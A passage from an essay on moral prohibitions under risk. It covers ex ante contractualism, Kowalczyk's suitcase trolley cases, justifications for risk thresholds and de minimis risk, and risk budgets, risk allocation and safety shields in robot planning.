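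He also argues from the case of the unidentifiable gene. The 100 people who carry it are doomed whether or not anyone knows their names, so he thinks we should treat them like the 100 known people. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, offers a version of the ex ante view that can support the same conclusion, because it discounts complaints by objective risk instead of by the risk given what the decision maker knows, and a carrier's objective risk is 100%. Rüger had already doubted that objective probabilities of the required kind exist.

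Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that two cases can differ morally even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Contractualists have to justify themselves to actual people, so Zameska gives priority to standpoints we know someone occupies over those that may turn out to belong to nobody. Jussi Suikkanen would instead count both the harms that actually occur and the risks people have to live under. A society that accepts the first vaccine may still owe something to the people the vaccine harms, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what contractualists should say about this.

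### People in suitcases

Another argument challenges any deontologist who thinks that ignorance of the victim's identity can affect what is permissible. Kowalczyk (2020) developed it in a chapter of his thesis, *Persons, Populations, and Value*, and later published a version as *People in Suitcases* (2023).

Aye, Bea and Cee are each trapped in a suitcase. Two of the suitcases are on a railway track, in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever to drop the suitcase on the footbridge onto the track, which will kill the person inside and save the other two. Pushing reduces each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three have reason to want you to push. If the suitcases were transparent, most deontologists would forbid pushing, because you would be killing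 a particular person to save two others.

Kowalczyk calls the view that you should push in the first case but not the second *ex-ante deontology*. This view differs slightly from a limit on each person's risk. With three suitcases, a 10% limit forbids pushing, since each person has a 33% chance of being the one you kill. With 20 suitcases, one on the footbridge and 19 on the track, that chance is 5%, so the limit allows you to push.

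Suppose the lever is rusty and takes over an hour to work. At 12:00 nobody knows who is where, but by 13:00 everyone will have looked out of their suitcases. If you stop pushing the lever then, the person on the footbridge will be mildly traumatized by having come close to death. Under ex-ante deontology, you should start at 12:00, because starting is in everyone's interest, and stop at 13:00, when you can see whom you would kill. Two people die and the third is traumatized. Walking away at the start would have been better for the third person and no worse for the others.

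You could avoid this by looking ahead and not starting if you know that you will stop. Kowalczyk compares this to a "decomposition test" in Frick's theory. But suppose the lever works instantly, and you can push it either at 12:00 or at 13:00. If you push at 12:00, hearing an hour of screaming will traumatize the two survivors. Waiting would be better for them, but you know that you won't push once you can see who is on the footbridge. So you push at 12:00 and traumatize them needlessly. If you already knew who was where, you would have reason to take a pill that made you forget. The driver who doesn't pick up the phone has the same problem.

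Alternatively, you could plan at 12:00 to push at 13:00, and keep to the plan even though you can then see your victim, because it was in everyone's interest when you made it. Kowalczyk finds a view of this kind in Thomson's *The Realm of Rights*. It avoids the pointless trauma, but it makes today's duties depend on the distant past. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that you would face this choice in 2020. Whether you may push would then depend on whether you also foresaw who would be in which suitcase, which is hard to believe.

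Kowalczyk generalizes the argument with a coin. If it lands heads, you can impose a loss of 6 on Bea to give Aye a gain of 10, and if it lands tails, you can do the reverse. Before the toss, a policy of always intervening gives each of them an expected gain of

½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2.

If you should adopt the policy and should do what you planned, you have to intervene after the toss. If your earlier ignorance makes no difference, you should also intervene when there was never a coin, so the prohibition on harming one person to help another no longer holds. A deontologist who accepts that you should adopt the policy has to reject one of the other two assumptions.

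### If you refuse to push

Deontologists who refuse to push even when nobody knows who is in which suitcase have to turn down something that everyone affected wants. Kowalczyk makes this harder to accept by adding a second track, with its own trolley and three suitcases of sand in the same arrangement. Button 1 swaps Aye's suitcase with the matching one on the second track and drops the suitcase on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley. This reduces Aye's risk of death from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else. Button 2 does the same for Aye and Bea, and button 3 does it for all three people.

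Button 1 is hard to object to. But if you press it, Bea can ask why you didn't press button 2, which would have helped her without making Aye worse off. Cee can then ask for button 3, which has the same effect on the three people as the original lever.

The chance that you kill one person and thereby save another is zero with button 1, two in three with button 2, and 100% with button 3. An aggregate limit on that chance might permit only button 1, but Bea would be worse off as a result. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism", because you would care more about how people die than about the people themselves. A deontologist can answer that how we treat people matters as well as what happens to them. That describes deontology fairly, but it makes it hard to say that the prohibition exists for the sake of the people in the suitcases.

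In *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes a version from the published paper in which these options come up on a timer in an awkward order. Stopping the timer at 12:00 moves nobody, at 12:30 moves all three, at 13:00 moves Aye and Bea, and at 13:30 moves only Aye. Never stopping it also moves nobody, but stopping it at 12:00 mildly traumatizes the survivor. A deontologist who accepts each single-person improvement knows that if she waits, she will stop the timer at 12:30 and certainly kill someone. To avoid that, she stops it at 12:00, which is worse for the survivor than never stopping it and better for nobody.

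Bentham's Bulldog also describes a doctor with ten patients in comas. Nine have a fatal disease, and she can't tell which. A medicine will cure those nine and kill the tenth. Giving it to everyone reduces each patient's risk of death from 90% to 10%. Most people think she should give it, but a deontologist who won't push the lever has to explain why this case is different. One possible explanation is that the doctor doesn't use the tenth patient's death to save the others.

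Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up prohibitions on harming some people to help others. That would be a lot to give up to avoid some pointless trauma, and a deontologist may prefer to accept one of these odd results. But the argument shows that nobody can justify prohibitions simply by appealing to each person's prospects.

### Limits on individuals, on totals and on both

An aggregate limit can apply either to the chance of wronging anyone or to the expected number of people wronged. The chance of wronging anyone can't exceed 100%, so it doesn't distinguish one victim from a million. In War Options, a 10% limit on that chance would forbid shooting the brother but allow bombing the building. The table therefore limits the expected number of people wronged to one. The individual limit is 10%.

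| Case | Highest individual risk | Expected number wronged | Individual limit | Aggregate limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two skiers, 4% each | 4% | 0.08 | permits | permits | permits |
| A million convictions | 0.005% | 50 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 | permits | forbids | forbids |
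| Vaccine, one-in-a-million risk each | 0.0001% | 100 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Vaccine, 100 known deaths | 100% | 100 | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The individual limit allows courts and vaccines and protects a few people from bearing all the danger, but it also allows any number of victims if the risk is spread widely enough. The aggregate limit gives the intuitive answer in War Options, but it rules out courts and a vaccine that would save millions. It would also allow killing one known person for certain, since the expected total is one.

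Using both limits rules out the worst acts that each allows on its own, but it also forbids everything that either one forbids. Joe can't use any of his tactics, and the war continues. A higher aggregate limit would allow the vaccine and the courts, but it would also allow Joe to bomb the building. The numbers also have to be chosen with some care. If the aggregate limit were 0.05 people, no one could face a risk above 5%, so the individual limit of 10% would never matter.

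Regulators add limits on large accidents, such as F–N curves, to their limits on individual risk, but British safety regulators also put a price on the total risk. Limiting each person's risk and also weighing the total would suit some of these cases better than adding a second limit. Suppose ending the war saves 20 million lives, and each expected wrongful killing counts as 1,000 deaths. Destroying a city then counts as a billion deaths and is forbidden, while the vaccine's 100 expected deaths count as 100,000 and are easily worth it. Joe still may not shoot the brother, whose risk is a tenth of a percentage point above the individual limit. He may bomb the building, which counts as 50,000 deaths, although this kills about 500 times as many innocent people on average as shooting the brother would.

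## Whether any cut-off can be justified, 2008 to 2025

Under a 10% limit, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can decide whether Joe's shot at the enemy leader's brother is forbidden. Critics who call such limits arbitrary have several complaints. One is that nothing in the idea of an innocent person favors 10% over 9% or 11%, and it is hard to say how anyone would find out which is right. Another is that a small change in probability at the limit makes a large moral difference. Tarsney asks how there could be nothing wrong with going to the game when there is a 27% chance that you promised to help a friend, if going is strictly forbidden when the chance is 28%.

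Critics also object to how a cut-off treats risks far below it, since a 10% limit puts a 0.001% risk in the same class as a 9.9% risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, works out the consequences of treating every risk below a cut-off as zero. Someone who does this is indifferent between a small chance of a disaster and a much smaller chance of it, and between a small chance of one death and the same chance of a million. They also won't bet on the ignored possibility at any odds, so someone who ignores the chance of a house fire wouldn't pay anything to insure against it.

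Lee-Stronach proves that some absolutist theories need a cut-off. Such a theory must contain a fixed limit if it gives a verdict on every act, permits some risks of a violation but forbids others that fall short of certainty, and judges each act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, whatever the alternatives are. The limit could be on expected harm or on how widely the outcomes vary, but someone still has to choose it.

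### A number from the costs of mistakes

In a criminal trial, one can calculate a limit from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and let q be the probability of guilt. Convicting has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − q), and acquitting has an expected cost of q. The court should therefore convict when

q > 10 × (1 − q), which means q > 10/11, or about 90.9%.

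The limit on the chance of innocence is then 1/11, or about 9.1%. In general, it is

t = G / (G + I),

where G is the cost of acquitting a guilty person and I is the cost of convicting an innocent one.

This answers every version of the complaint. There is a reason for the threshold's value, and little changes when a case crosses it. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then at a 9% chance of innocence the expected loss is 0.90 from convicting and 0.91 from acquitting, which is almost a tie. Risks far from the threshold count differently, because convicting someone with a 1% chance of innocence has an expected loss of only 0.10.

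But the limit depends on the sizes of two finite penalties. If freeing a likely serial killer is as bad as punishing an innocent man, the court may convict a defendant who has up to a 50% chance of being innocent. If punishing an innocent man is 100 times as bad, the limit is about 1%. Someone who agrees with Anscombe that no benefit could justify knowingly punishing the innocent has to make I infinite, which reduces the limit to zero and means the courts must close.

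A legislature could calculate the limit for typical crimes and tell juries to apply it without recalculating. This can be justified because jurors who fear a defendant may exaggerate the danger of freeing him. But that justification gives an absolutist no reason to follow the rule when the danger is real and everyone knows it.

### A number from dominance

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to derive a limit without assigning a weight to violations. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

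Suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and one that pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket pays nothing on heads, so it isn't better in every outcome. But both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing the heads ticket.

There is a probability p that the man with tickets to the game promised to help his friend paint. For an absolutist about promises, breaking the promise is the worst outcome and keeping it is the best. If the man never promised, he would rather watch the game than paint. The table ranks the four outcomes from worst to best.

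| Outcome at least as good as | Chance if he paints | Chance if he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 1 − p |
| Seeing the game without having promised | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise | p | 0% |

If p is at least 1 − p, meaning 50% or more, painting does at least as well as the game in every row, so he should paint. At 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching the level in the third row and painting has only a 49% chance, so neither option dominates and the argument no longer rules out the game. If there is also a one-in-three chance that his team will lose, and he would enjoy that less than painting, the game's chance in the third row falls to two-thirds of 1 − p, which lowers the limit on p to 40%.

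The argument depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so it works equally well if a broken promise is very bad but not infinitely bad. Tarsney notes that Catholic theologians had defended a similar 50% rule, called probabiliorism.

A 50% limit is very lax for serious wrongs. It would allow a judge to punish someone with a 49% chance of being innocent, and it sets the same limit for killing as for telling a white lie. Tarsney presents it as a minimum, which deontologists can tighten by adding other principles of caution. Those principles would have to supply the stricter number, which would also need to be justified.

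The derivation also assumes that keeping the promise is the best outcome of all. The parallel assumption about obeying a prohibition on killing is less plausible. Suppose the driver with the antidote stays at home on a day when the trip would have killed a pedestrian. If staying at home is merely neutral, it has no chance of being as good as saving 20 people, while driving has a chance of 1 − p. Staying at home then dominates only if the trip is certain to kill. To get a limit of 50%, one has to count not killing a pedestrian as supremely valuable, even though it is an ordinary part of most people's days.

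Tarsney has a partial answer. If the agent is also uncertain about other things that affect the value of every option, the derivation no longer needs that assumption, and the limit can fall close to zero. The limit also becomes stricter for worse violations and looser when complying requires a greater sacrifice. However, the limit then depends on how uncertain the agent is about matters that may have nothing to do with the pedestrian.

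### Vague, conventional and variable limits

A deontologist could say instead that the limit is vague. Nobody can name the number of hairs that separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Perhaps a 0.01% risk of killing is clearly acceptable in a good cause, a 20% risk clearly isn't, and nothing settles the cases in between. That removes the jump, but a driver with a 1% risk of killing someone still has to decide whether to set off. Vagueness also doesn't explain why the unclear zone is around 1% rather than 40%.

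Another answer is that the number is a convention. A country needs some voting age, and 18 is good enough even if 17 or 19 would have worked as well. Once people rely on a number, they have a reason to keep it. The figures that safety engineers took from accident records and public inquiries can have this kind of authority, but an absolutist needs a stronger justification. If an act with a 1.1% risk of killing one person would save a million others, the advantages of a predictable rule don't justify letting the million die.

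The limit could also vary. If it depends only on how serious the wrong is, each prohibition needs its own number. A limit that rises with the benefits avoids the jump, but if it reaches 100%, the prohibition is no longer absolute. If it levels off at 10%, the absolutist has to defend that figure.

Barrington proposes a different kind of limit, called Filtered Maximization. An agent gives each outcome a "duty value", rejects every act whose expected duty value falls below a minimum, and chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. This can distinguish a 0.9% chance of killing one person from a 0.9% chance of killing a crowd, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

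### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that moral theories can keep strict priorities and still give sensible advice about risk. His model scores deaths before lesser harms. It permits acts like the drive to the pharmacy by leaving out outcomes improbable enough to ignore and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. He judges whether an outcome is improbable enough by comparing its probability with that of the same act's most likely outcome.

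Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 5 million and the drive has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing someone. The agent may ignore that risk, so both options score zero for deaths, and the drive is the better option because it relieves the headache. If the risk were 1 in a million, it would count, and no number of headaches could justify the drive. A doctor could still use a medicine with a 1% chance of killing a patient who would otherwise die, because giving the medicine and withholding it both put a life at risk.

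Martin Smith, whose own model builds on this one, argues that people should ignore remote risks, and not only for convenience. Ignoring a remote risk of death lets the friend's pain influence the decision, which it cannot do while that risk remains in the calculation, however small.

The jump at the line is still enormous, because lowering the risk from slightly above 1 in 5 million to slightly below it can let a single headache decide the matter where a billion counted for nothing before. Lee-Stronach lets the cut-off vary with the stakes and the time available, but this doesn't make the jump smaller.

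### Abnormal instead of improbable

Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024) applies the cut-off to how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need given the agent's evidence. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a well-maintained car would need a good deal of explanation, such as brake failure or someone running into the road. But suppose the agent picks a pill for a friend at random from a pile of 100 million, one of which is poisoned. Picking the poisoned pill would be exactly as improbable as the accident, yet it would need no special explanation, since the agent had to pick some pill.

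Smith gives each possibility a whole-number rank, starting at 0 for those that need no explanation. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B, because explaining the easier one is enough. The agent may ignore outcomes above a chosen rank and weighs the others by their probabilities. One advantage over a cut-off on probability is that nobody can make a risk ignorable by dividing it into smaller possibilities.

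Nozick hoped for this kind of theory, which starts from a feature of risky acts other than their probability. A rise in probability from 0.9% to 1.1% no longer matters in itself, and when the verdict changes, it is because of a difference that people can recognize. Someone still has to choose the rank, and the theory still treats all ignored risks the same.

Smith's model also has some odd results. An agent may never hand over a random pill to cure a headache, even if only one in a billion is poisoned, because the model rules out every risk that works like a lottery. Yet it can allow an agent to ignore an outcome that is highly probable but abnormal. Smith finds this troubling and suggests a stricter cut-off when the stakes are high, but leaves a full answer for later.

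### Objections to ignoring risks

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) reject every cut-off of this kind. They argue that it will either recommend ignoring things nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use. A cut-off applied to one person at a time can ignore deaths that are certain to happen. If 100 million people each face a 1-in-10-million risk of death, about ten of them will die, but a cut-off of 1 in 5 million would ignore the risk to every one of them.

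They later made three objections to the abnormality version, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. In one objection, two paints for a playground are identical except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely abnormal genetic condition. If the buyer may ignore that possibility, the paints count as equally good, although one is clearly worse. Smith is willing to accept this result but also offers a way to avoid it. When two options tie, the agent should consider the ignored risks and choose the option with the higher ordinary expected value.

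The tie-break works only if the options tie. If the dangerous paint is a penny cheaper, it is the better option once the buyer ignores the risk of cancer, so the theory permits buying it. The second objection is that the theory lets people ignore risks they could remove at very little cost. Some illnesses are abnormal but cheap to treat, and others, such as early Lyme disease, may have no symptoms.

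Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A rash or a tick bite would make Lyme disease much less abnormal, while a healthy person booking a holiday may reasonably ignore the possibility. This seems right for the holiday but is less convincing for a health service deciding whether to screen people without symptoms, since screening is meant to find illnesses that nothing in the person's condition suggests.

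The last objection is that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. One example is a dangerously high level of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. Smith answers that a high level isn't abnormal in his sense just because average levels are low, though it would be if the materials had tested clean. He also denies that people must consider every extreme possibility. When someone chooses between two grocery shops, one route might carry a slightly higher chance of crashing into a diplomat's car and so preventing talks that would have averted a nuclear war. That tiny chance multiplied by the harm of the war could outweigh the distance and the prices. Most people would agree that it shouldn't, though Farmer's complaint about disregarding "incredible" reactor accidents applies here too.

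The debate has since turned to whether risks "add up". Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson argue that they do, and object to the abnormality account on that basis. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting what counts as a maximal risk partly avoids this criticism.

### A finite weight instead

Huemer's alternative needs no cut-off. It multiplies a finite weight W by the probability of a violation, so smaller risks always count for less than larger ones. The agent still has to choose W, and has no reason to prefer 1,000 lives to 1,100, but this choice matters less than the choice of a limit. For the driver with the antidote, raising W from 1,000 to 1,100 raises the weight of her 0.5% risk from 5 lives to 5.5. The trip would save 20 lives, so it is still clearly permissible. Only acts that were already close to a tie change status.

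This view preserves much of ordinary deontology. If W is 1,000, nobody may kill one person to save two others, or even 999. Huemer points out that justice and individual rights can still be very important and give way only in extreme circumstances.

A defender of absolute prohibitions who accepts a risk of a violation must also accept a violation that is certain, if the benefit is greater. Suppose she gives killing an innocent person a finite weight W, measured in lives saved, and thinks an agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then 1% of W can't be more than 10, so W can't be more than 1,000, and she has to permit an act that is certain to kill an innocent person if it saves more than 1,000 others. Tarsney reaches a similar result without assuming a finite weight. He has one agent take the same 1% risk 1,000 times, combines the risks into a single choice,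 and then supposes that exactly ten of the victims are innocent and that the agent knows their names. An absolutist who accepts every step must allow the agent to kill ten innocent people to save 10,000.

She also can no longer give lives priority over trivial goods. If a headache is a millionth as bad as a death, curing more than a billion headaches would justify killing someone. One could prevent this by counting each further headache for less, so that their total never reaches the weight of a killing. Smith objects that this values different people's well-being differently.

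Tarsney thinks deontologists who multiply weights by probabilities give up most of what made their view distinctive, and end up with a theory less appealing than either utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. But he admits it is natural to want a prohibition's force to depend on both the probability and the seriousness of the violation, which leads towards multiplying them. A deontologist with a stakes threshold of 1,000 lives gives up relatively little by multiplying, since she already permits acts that are certain to kill someone when they would save enough people, but Anscombe would have to give up the claim that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences.

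## Planning under a risk budget, 2008 to 2026

A cut-off for single acts, however well justified, does not limit the total risk of a long series. Engineers who plan robot missions address this by setting a risk limit for the whole mission and then working out how to allocate it across the mission.

Their usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, such as an underwater vehicle's position and speed. The planner chooses an action and earns a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process also gives each action a cost and requires

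E[total cost] ≤ d,

where d is the limit.

This limits only the average cost. A policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000, and otherwise no cost, meets a limit of 10. Ono, Williams and Blackmore objected in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) that neither such a limit nor a large penalty for failure can guarantee an upper bound on the probability of failure. They wanted passengers of a small automated aircraft to be able to request a flight with less than a 1% chance of missing its stops and less than a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

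A suitable choice of cost answers the objection about averages. Suppose the first violation in a run costs 1 and nothing else costs anything. The total cost is then 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so

E[total cost] = P(at least one violation in the run),

and a limit of 0.01 on the expected cost is a 1% limit on the whole run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a version of this equivalence. Another common formulation, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, charges 1 for every step in an unsafe state. That is safe but can be too strict. A vehicle with a 0.5% chance of drifting into a forbidden zone and staying there for ten steps has an expected cost of 0.05, five times the limit.

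Learning algorithms often discount later costs, which weakens limits on late violations. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the survival requirement at each step with a single discounted one, which a policy can meet even if its chance of surviving to a late step is too low. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, bounds how far the total risk can exceed the nominal limit. With a discount of 1% per step over 100 steps, a violation at the last step counts only 37% as much as one at the first, and a nominal 1% limit allows a total risk of up to 1.7%. Cutting the allowance for each step by 42% keeps the total risk within 1%, but rules out some policies that already met that limit.

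### Three ways to apply a 1% limit

An agent with 100 opportunities, each with a benefit of 1 and a 0.4% risk of a violation, can apply a 1% limit in three ways.

| Rule | Acts permitted | Total benefit | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each act | 100 | 100 | 33.0% |
| 1% in total, divided equally (0.01% each) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% in total, shared | 2 | 2 | 0.8% |

Equal division rules out every act, because each is 40 times too risky for its share and the agent has no safer way to do it. A shared budget permits two acts and leaves 0.2% unused. If lotteries are acceptable, the agent could use the rest by tossing a coin and doing a third act on heads. A shared budget also requires foresight. If the 60th and 80th acts had a benefit of 50 each, an agent who had used the budget on the first two acts would have too little left to do either.

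A risk budget has to cover a definite period, which is easier to set for a survey mission than for a life. If the agent runs indefinitely, any constant yearly risk eventually uses up the budget. The yearly shares can instead shrink, with 0.5% for the first year, 0.25% for the second and so on, so that they never total more than 1%, but the agent may then do almost nothing in later years. Renewing the 1% every year avoids this but allows a 63% chance of at least one violation over a century.

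### Spending risk where it buys most

In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) explain risk allocation with the example of a racing driver whose chance of hitting a wall during the race must not exceed 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one everywhere else. Their algorithm finds such a plan by repeated adjustment.

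1. Give every step an equal share of the total risk.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin, and find the best path that respects all the margins.
3. Where the path stays clear of the margin, the step isn't using its whole share, so take back part of the unused risk.
4. Divide the recovered risk among the steps where the path touches the margin, and plan again.

Suppose four steps split a 1% risk limit equally, so each gets 0.25%, but two of them use only 0.05% each. Moving half of their unused risk to the other two steps lowers their shares to 0.15% and raises the others to 0.35%. The shares still add up to 1%, so by the union bound the whole plan stays within the limit. No round of this process makes the plan worse, though it may stop before finding the best plan.

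Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated survey vehicle, using real seafloor data from Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the bottom as possible for 20 steps of five seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. An older method, which spread the risk evenly, had a crash risk below 1 in 100,000 and scored 99.3 for average altitude, where lower is better. Risk allocation scored 55.2 with a crash risk of 3.7%, and it took much of its allowed risk near the top of an underwater mountain. A third method, based on random samples, scored 51.1, but its crash risk was 8.5%, and it needed eight minutes to plan a 100-second dive. *Iterative Risk Allocation* reports a second test, on 237 random problems, in which risk allocation's plans needed on average about a quarter of the control effort of the older method's.

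Where the risk falls matters more for pedestrians than for a survey vehicle. On city streets, the same algorithm would allow the most risk where speed saves the most time, and people there would bear that risk. A planner could prevent this by also capping each person's risk.

### Landing on Mars

NASA's operators decided whether to correct the course of the spacecraft carrying the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, before each entered the atmosphere, by checking whether its chance of landing safely was above 91% for Spirit or 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) automated this kind of decision for a future mission. Their simulated lander steers in three stages, each with some random error, and has to avoid rocks and steep slopes. The planner minimizes the distance the rover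 must then drive to reach its scientific targets. It adds a penalty for each failed landing and adjusts the penalty until the risk of a failed landing is within the limit.

| Limit on failure | Risk of the chosen plan | Expected driving distance | Penalty for a failed landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 637.8 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | 911 m |

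The penalty of 725 meters of driving for losing a Mars lander is a shadow price, so it depends on the terrain and the risk limit rather than the value of the lander. Under the 1% limit, the planner accepts almost all of the allowed risk to save about 7 meters of driving, a trade that any mission manager would reject. The middle row also shows a duality gap in practice. No penalty produces a risk of exactly 0.1%, because at a penalty of about 800 meters the best landing target jumps from one part of the site to another.

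### When a plan looks wrong halfway

Without a constraint, the best policy for a Markov decision process remains the best from any state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and it lets a planner solve a long problem one step at a time. The principle can fail when a constraint applies to the whole run, as Haviv showed with an example in 1996.

A system moves with equal probability into one of two branches. In the first, it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the planner does. In the second, the planner chooses between a safe option that earns $10 per step and another that earns $20 but spends 10% of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. The $20 option would bring it to

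½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%,

so the planner has to choose the $10 option. But once the system is in the second branch, the first can no longer happen, and 10% is below the limit.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, show that the plan is still optimal if one adjusts the limit for the second branch to the 5% of the allowance that the first branch leaves. They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, who blamed the form of the constraint. Alexander Shapiro likewise wanted decisions not to depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Chong and his coauthors recommend constraining only what the planner controls, which would exclude the unavoidable 20%.

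The adjustment can also loosen a limit far too much in an unlikely branch, which is why the clairvoyant driver could make a trip she knew would kill someone.

A limit on CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, causes a similar problem. Suppose a bank makes a $100 million loan. There is a 10% chance of bad news. If it comes, the borrower has a 40% chance of defaulting; otherwise there is no risk of default. The bank can hold the loan throughout or sell it after bad news at a loss of $90 million. Its average loss in the worst 5% of cases must not exceed $95 million.

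| Plan | Expected loss at the start ($ million) | CVaR at the start ($ million) | CVaR after bad news ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the loan | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| Sell after bad news | 9 | 90 | 90 |

At the start both plans are within the limit, and the bank chooses to hold because holding has the smaller expected loss. If bad news arrives, holding would then break the limit, so the bank has to sell. It would have done better on average by keeping to its plan.

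### Risks survived and violations committed

Suppose the agent with 100 opportunities has done two acts and learned that neither was a violation. Those acts can no longer go wrong, so it is tempting to start again with a new budget of 1%. That would permit two more acts, then another two, and eventually all 100, with a total risk of 33%. To keep the total at 1%, the agent has to go on counting risks already survived. The good news increases the remaining budget only from about 0.20% to

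(1% − 0.798%) / 99.2% = 0.203%.

A violation has the opposite effect. Once one has occurred, a limit on the probability of at least one violation no longer restricts the agent, as with the bystander who learns that the first skier was innocent. An agent could plan to do two acts, stop if both go well, and do the other 98 if either goes wrong. The chance of at least one violation is still 0.8%. The loophole is harmless for a robot that a crash would destroy, but a moral agent can't treat a first killing as permission for more.

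Limiting the expected number of violations to 0.01 only partly solves the problem. The plan above fails because it has 0.0111 expected violations. But an agent who did 62 more acts after a violation, instead of 98, would pass, because that branch is so unlikely. To prevent this, the agent needs a further limit that applies after a violation, such as 1% for the rest of the run.

One standard remedy for inconsistency is to treat the remaining risk budget as part of the state. In *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015), Chow and Pavone have the planner choose an action together with a risk limit for each state that might follow. When risk is an ordinary probability, the average of those limits, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current limit. A planner with a 1% limit and two equally likely branches could allot 0.5% to one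 and 1.5% to the other. The agent then keeps to the limit for the state it reaches, so it has no reason to revise the plan. But the planner has to solve the problem for every combination of state and remaining budget, which can take far more computation. Two agents in the same situation may also be permitted different actions because of their pasts, like the jurors who needed different standards of proof.

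Chow and Pavone also change how the planner measures risk. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to some later time, and the first will then look at least as safe as the second, whatever happens in between. A time-consistent measure, as they define it, also rates the first plan at least as safe now. CVaR for the whole loan is not time-consistent, because it rates selling as safer after bad news and equally safe without it, but riskier at the start.

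The planner can get a consistent measure by calculating CVaR one step at a time, starting from the end. Holding the loan has a CVaR of $100 million after bad news and zero otherwise. Since bad news has a 10% chance, the worst 5% of cases at the start all involve it, and the nested CVaR is $100 million. Selling has a nested CVaR of $90 million. The bank now plans from the start to sell, and its expected loss rises from $4 million to $9 million. The nested figure is also harder to interpret, because it averages the worst cases of the worst cases.

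### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before an agent takes it and blocks those that are too dangerous. A probabilistic shield calculates the chance of avoiding all bad states after the action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses such shields to prevent collisions in simulated self-parking cars and compares two kinds of threshold.

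An absolute threshold of 0.6 permits an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least 60%. A relative threshold of 0.6 permits it if that chance is at least 60% of the safest available action's chance.

| Chance of avoiding harm with the safest action | Absolute threshold permits | Relative threshold permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% or more | 60% or more |
| 75% | 60% or more | 45% or more |
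| 50% | nothing | 30% or more |

The relative threshold always permits something, but it becomes more lenient as the situation gets more dangerous. An absolute threshold is stricter where it matters most, but it needs a fallback in the last row, and Cano Córdoba's is to take the safest action. Hawley's two-step rule needed the same fallback for the doctor with 30 patients. In a moral setting, the absolute threshold with a fallback seems better, since a dangerous situation is a poor reason to add avoidable danger.

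Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole run. In a simplified version of Cano Córdoba's example, an agent can choose a safe exit or an action with a 1% chance of disaster that otherwise returns it to the same place. A shield that requires a 99% chance of safety permits the risky action, on the assumption that the agent will take the exit next time. But the agent then faces the same choice again and may never take the exit. If it takes the risky action 100 times, the chance of disaster is 63%. A shield with a 1% limit would likewise permit all 100 acts with a 0.4% risk each, because the agent could always stop after the next one. To limit the total risk, the shield would have to track the risk the agent has already taken.

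### When the probabilities are unknown

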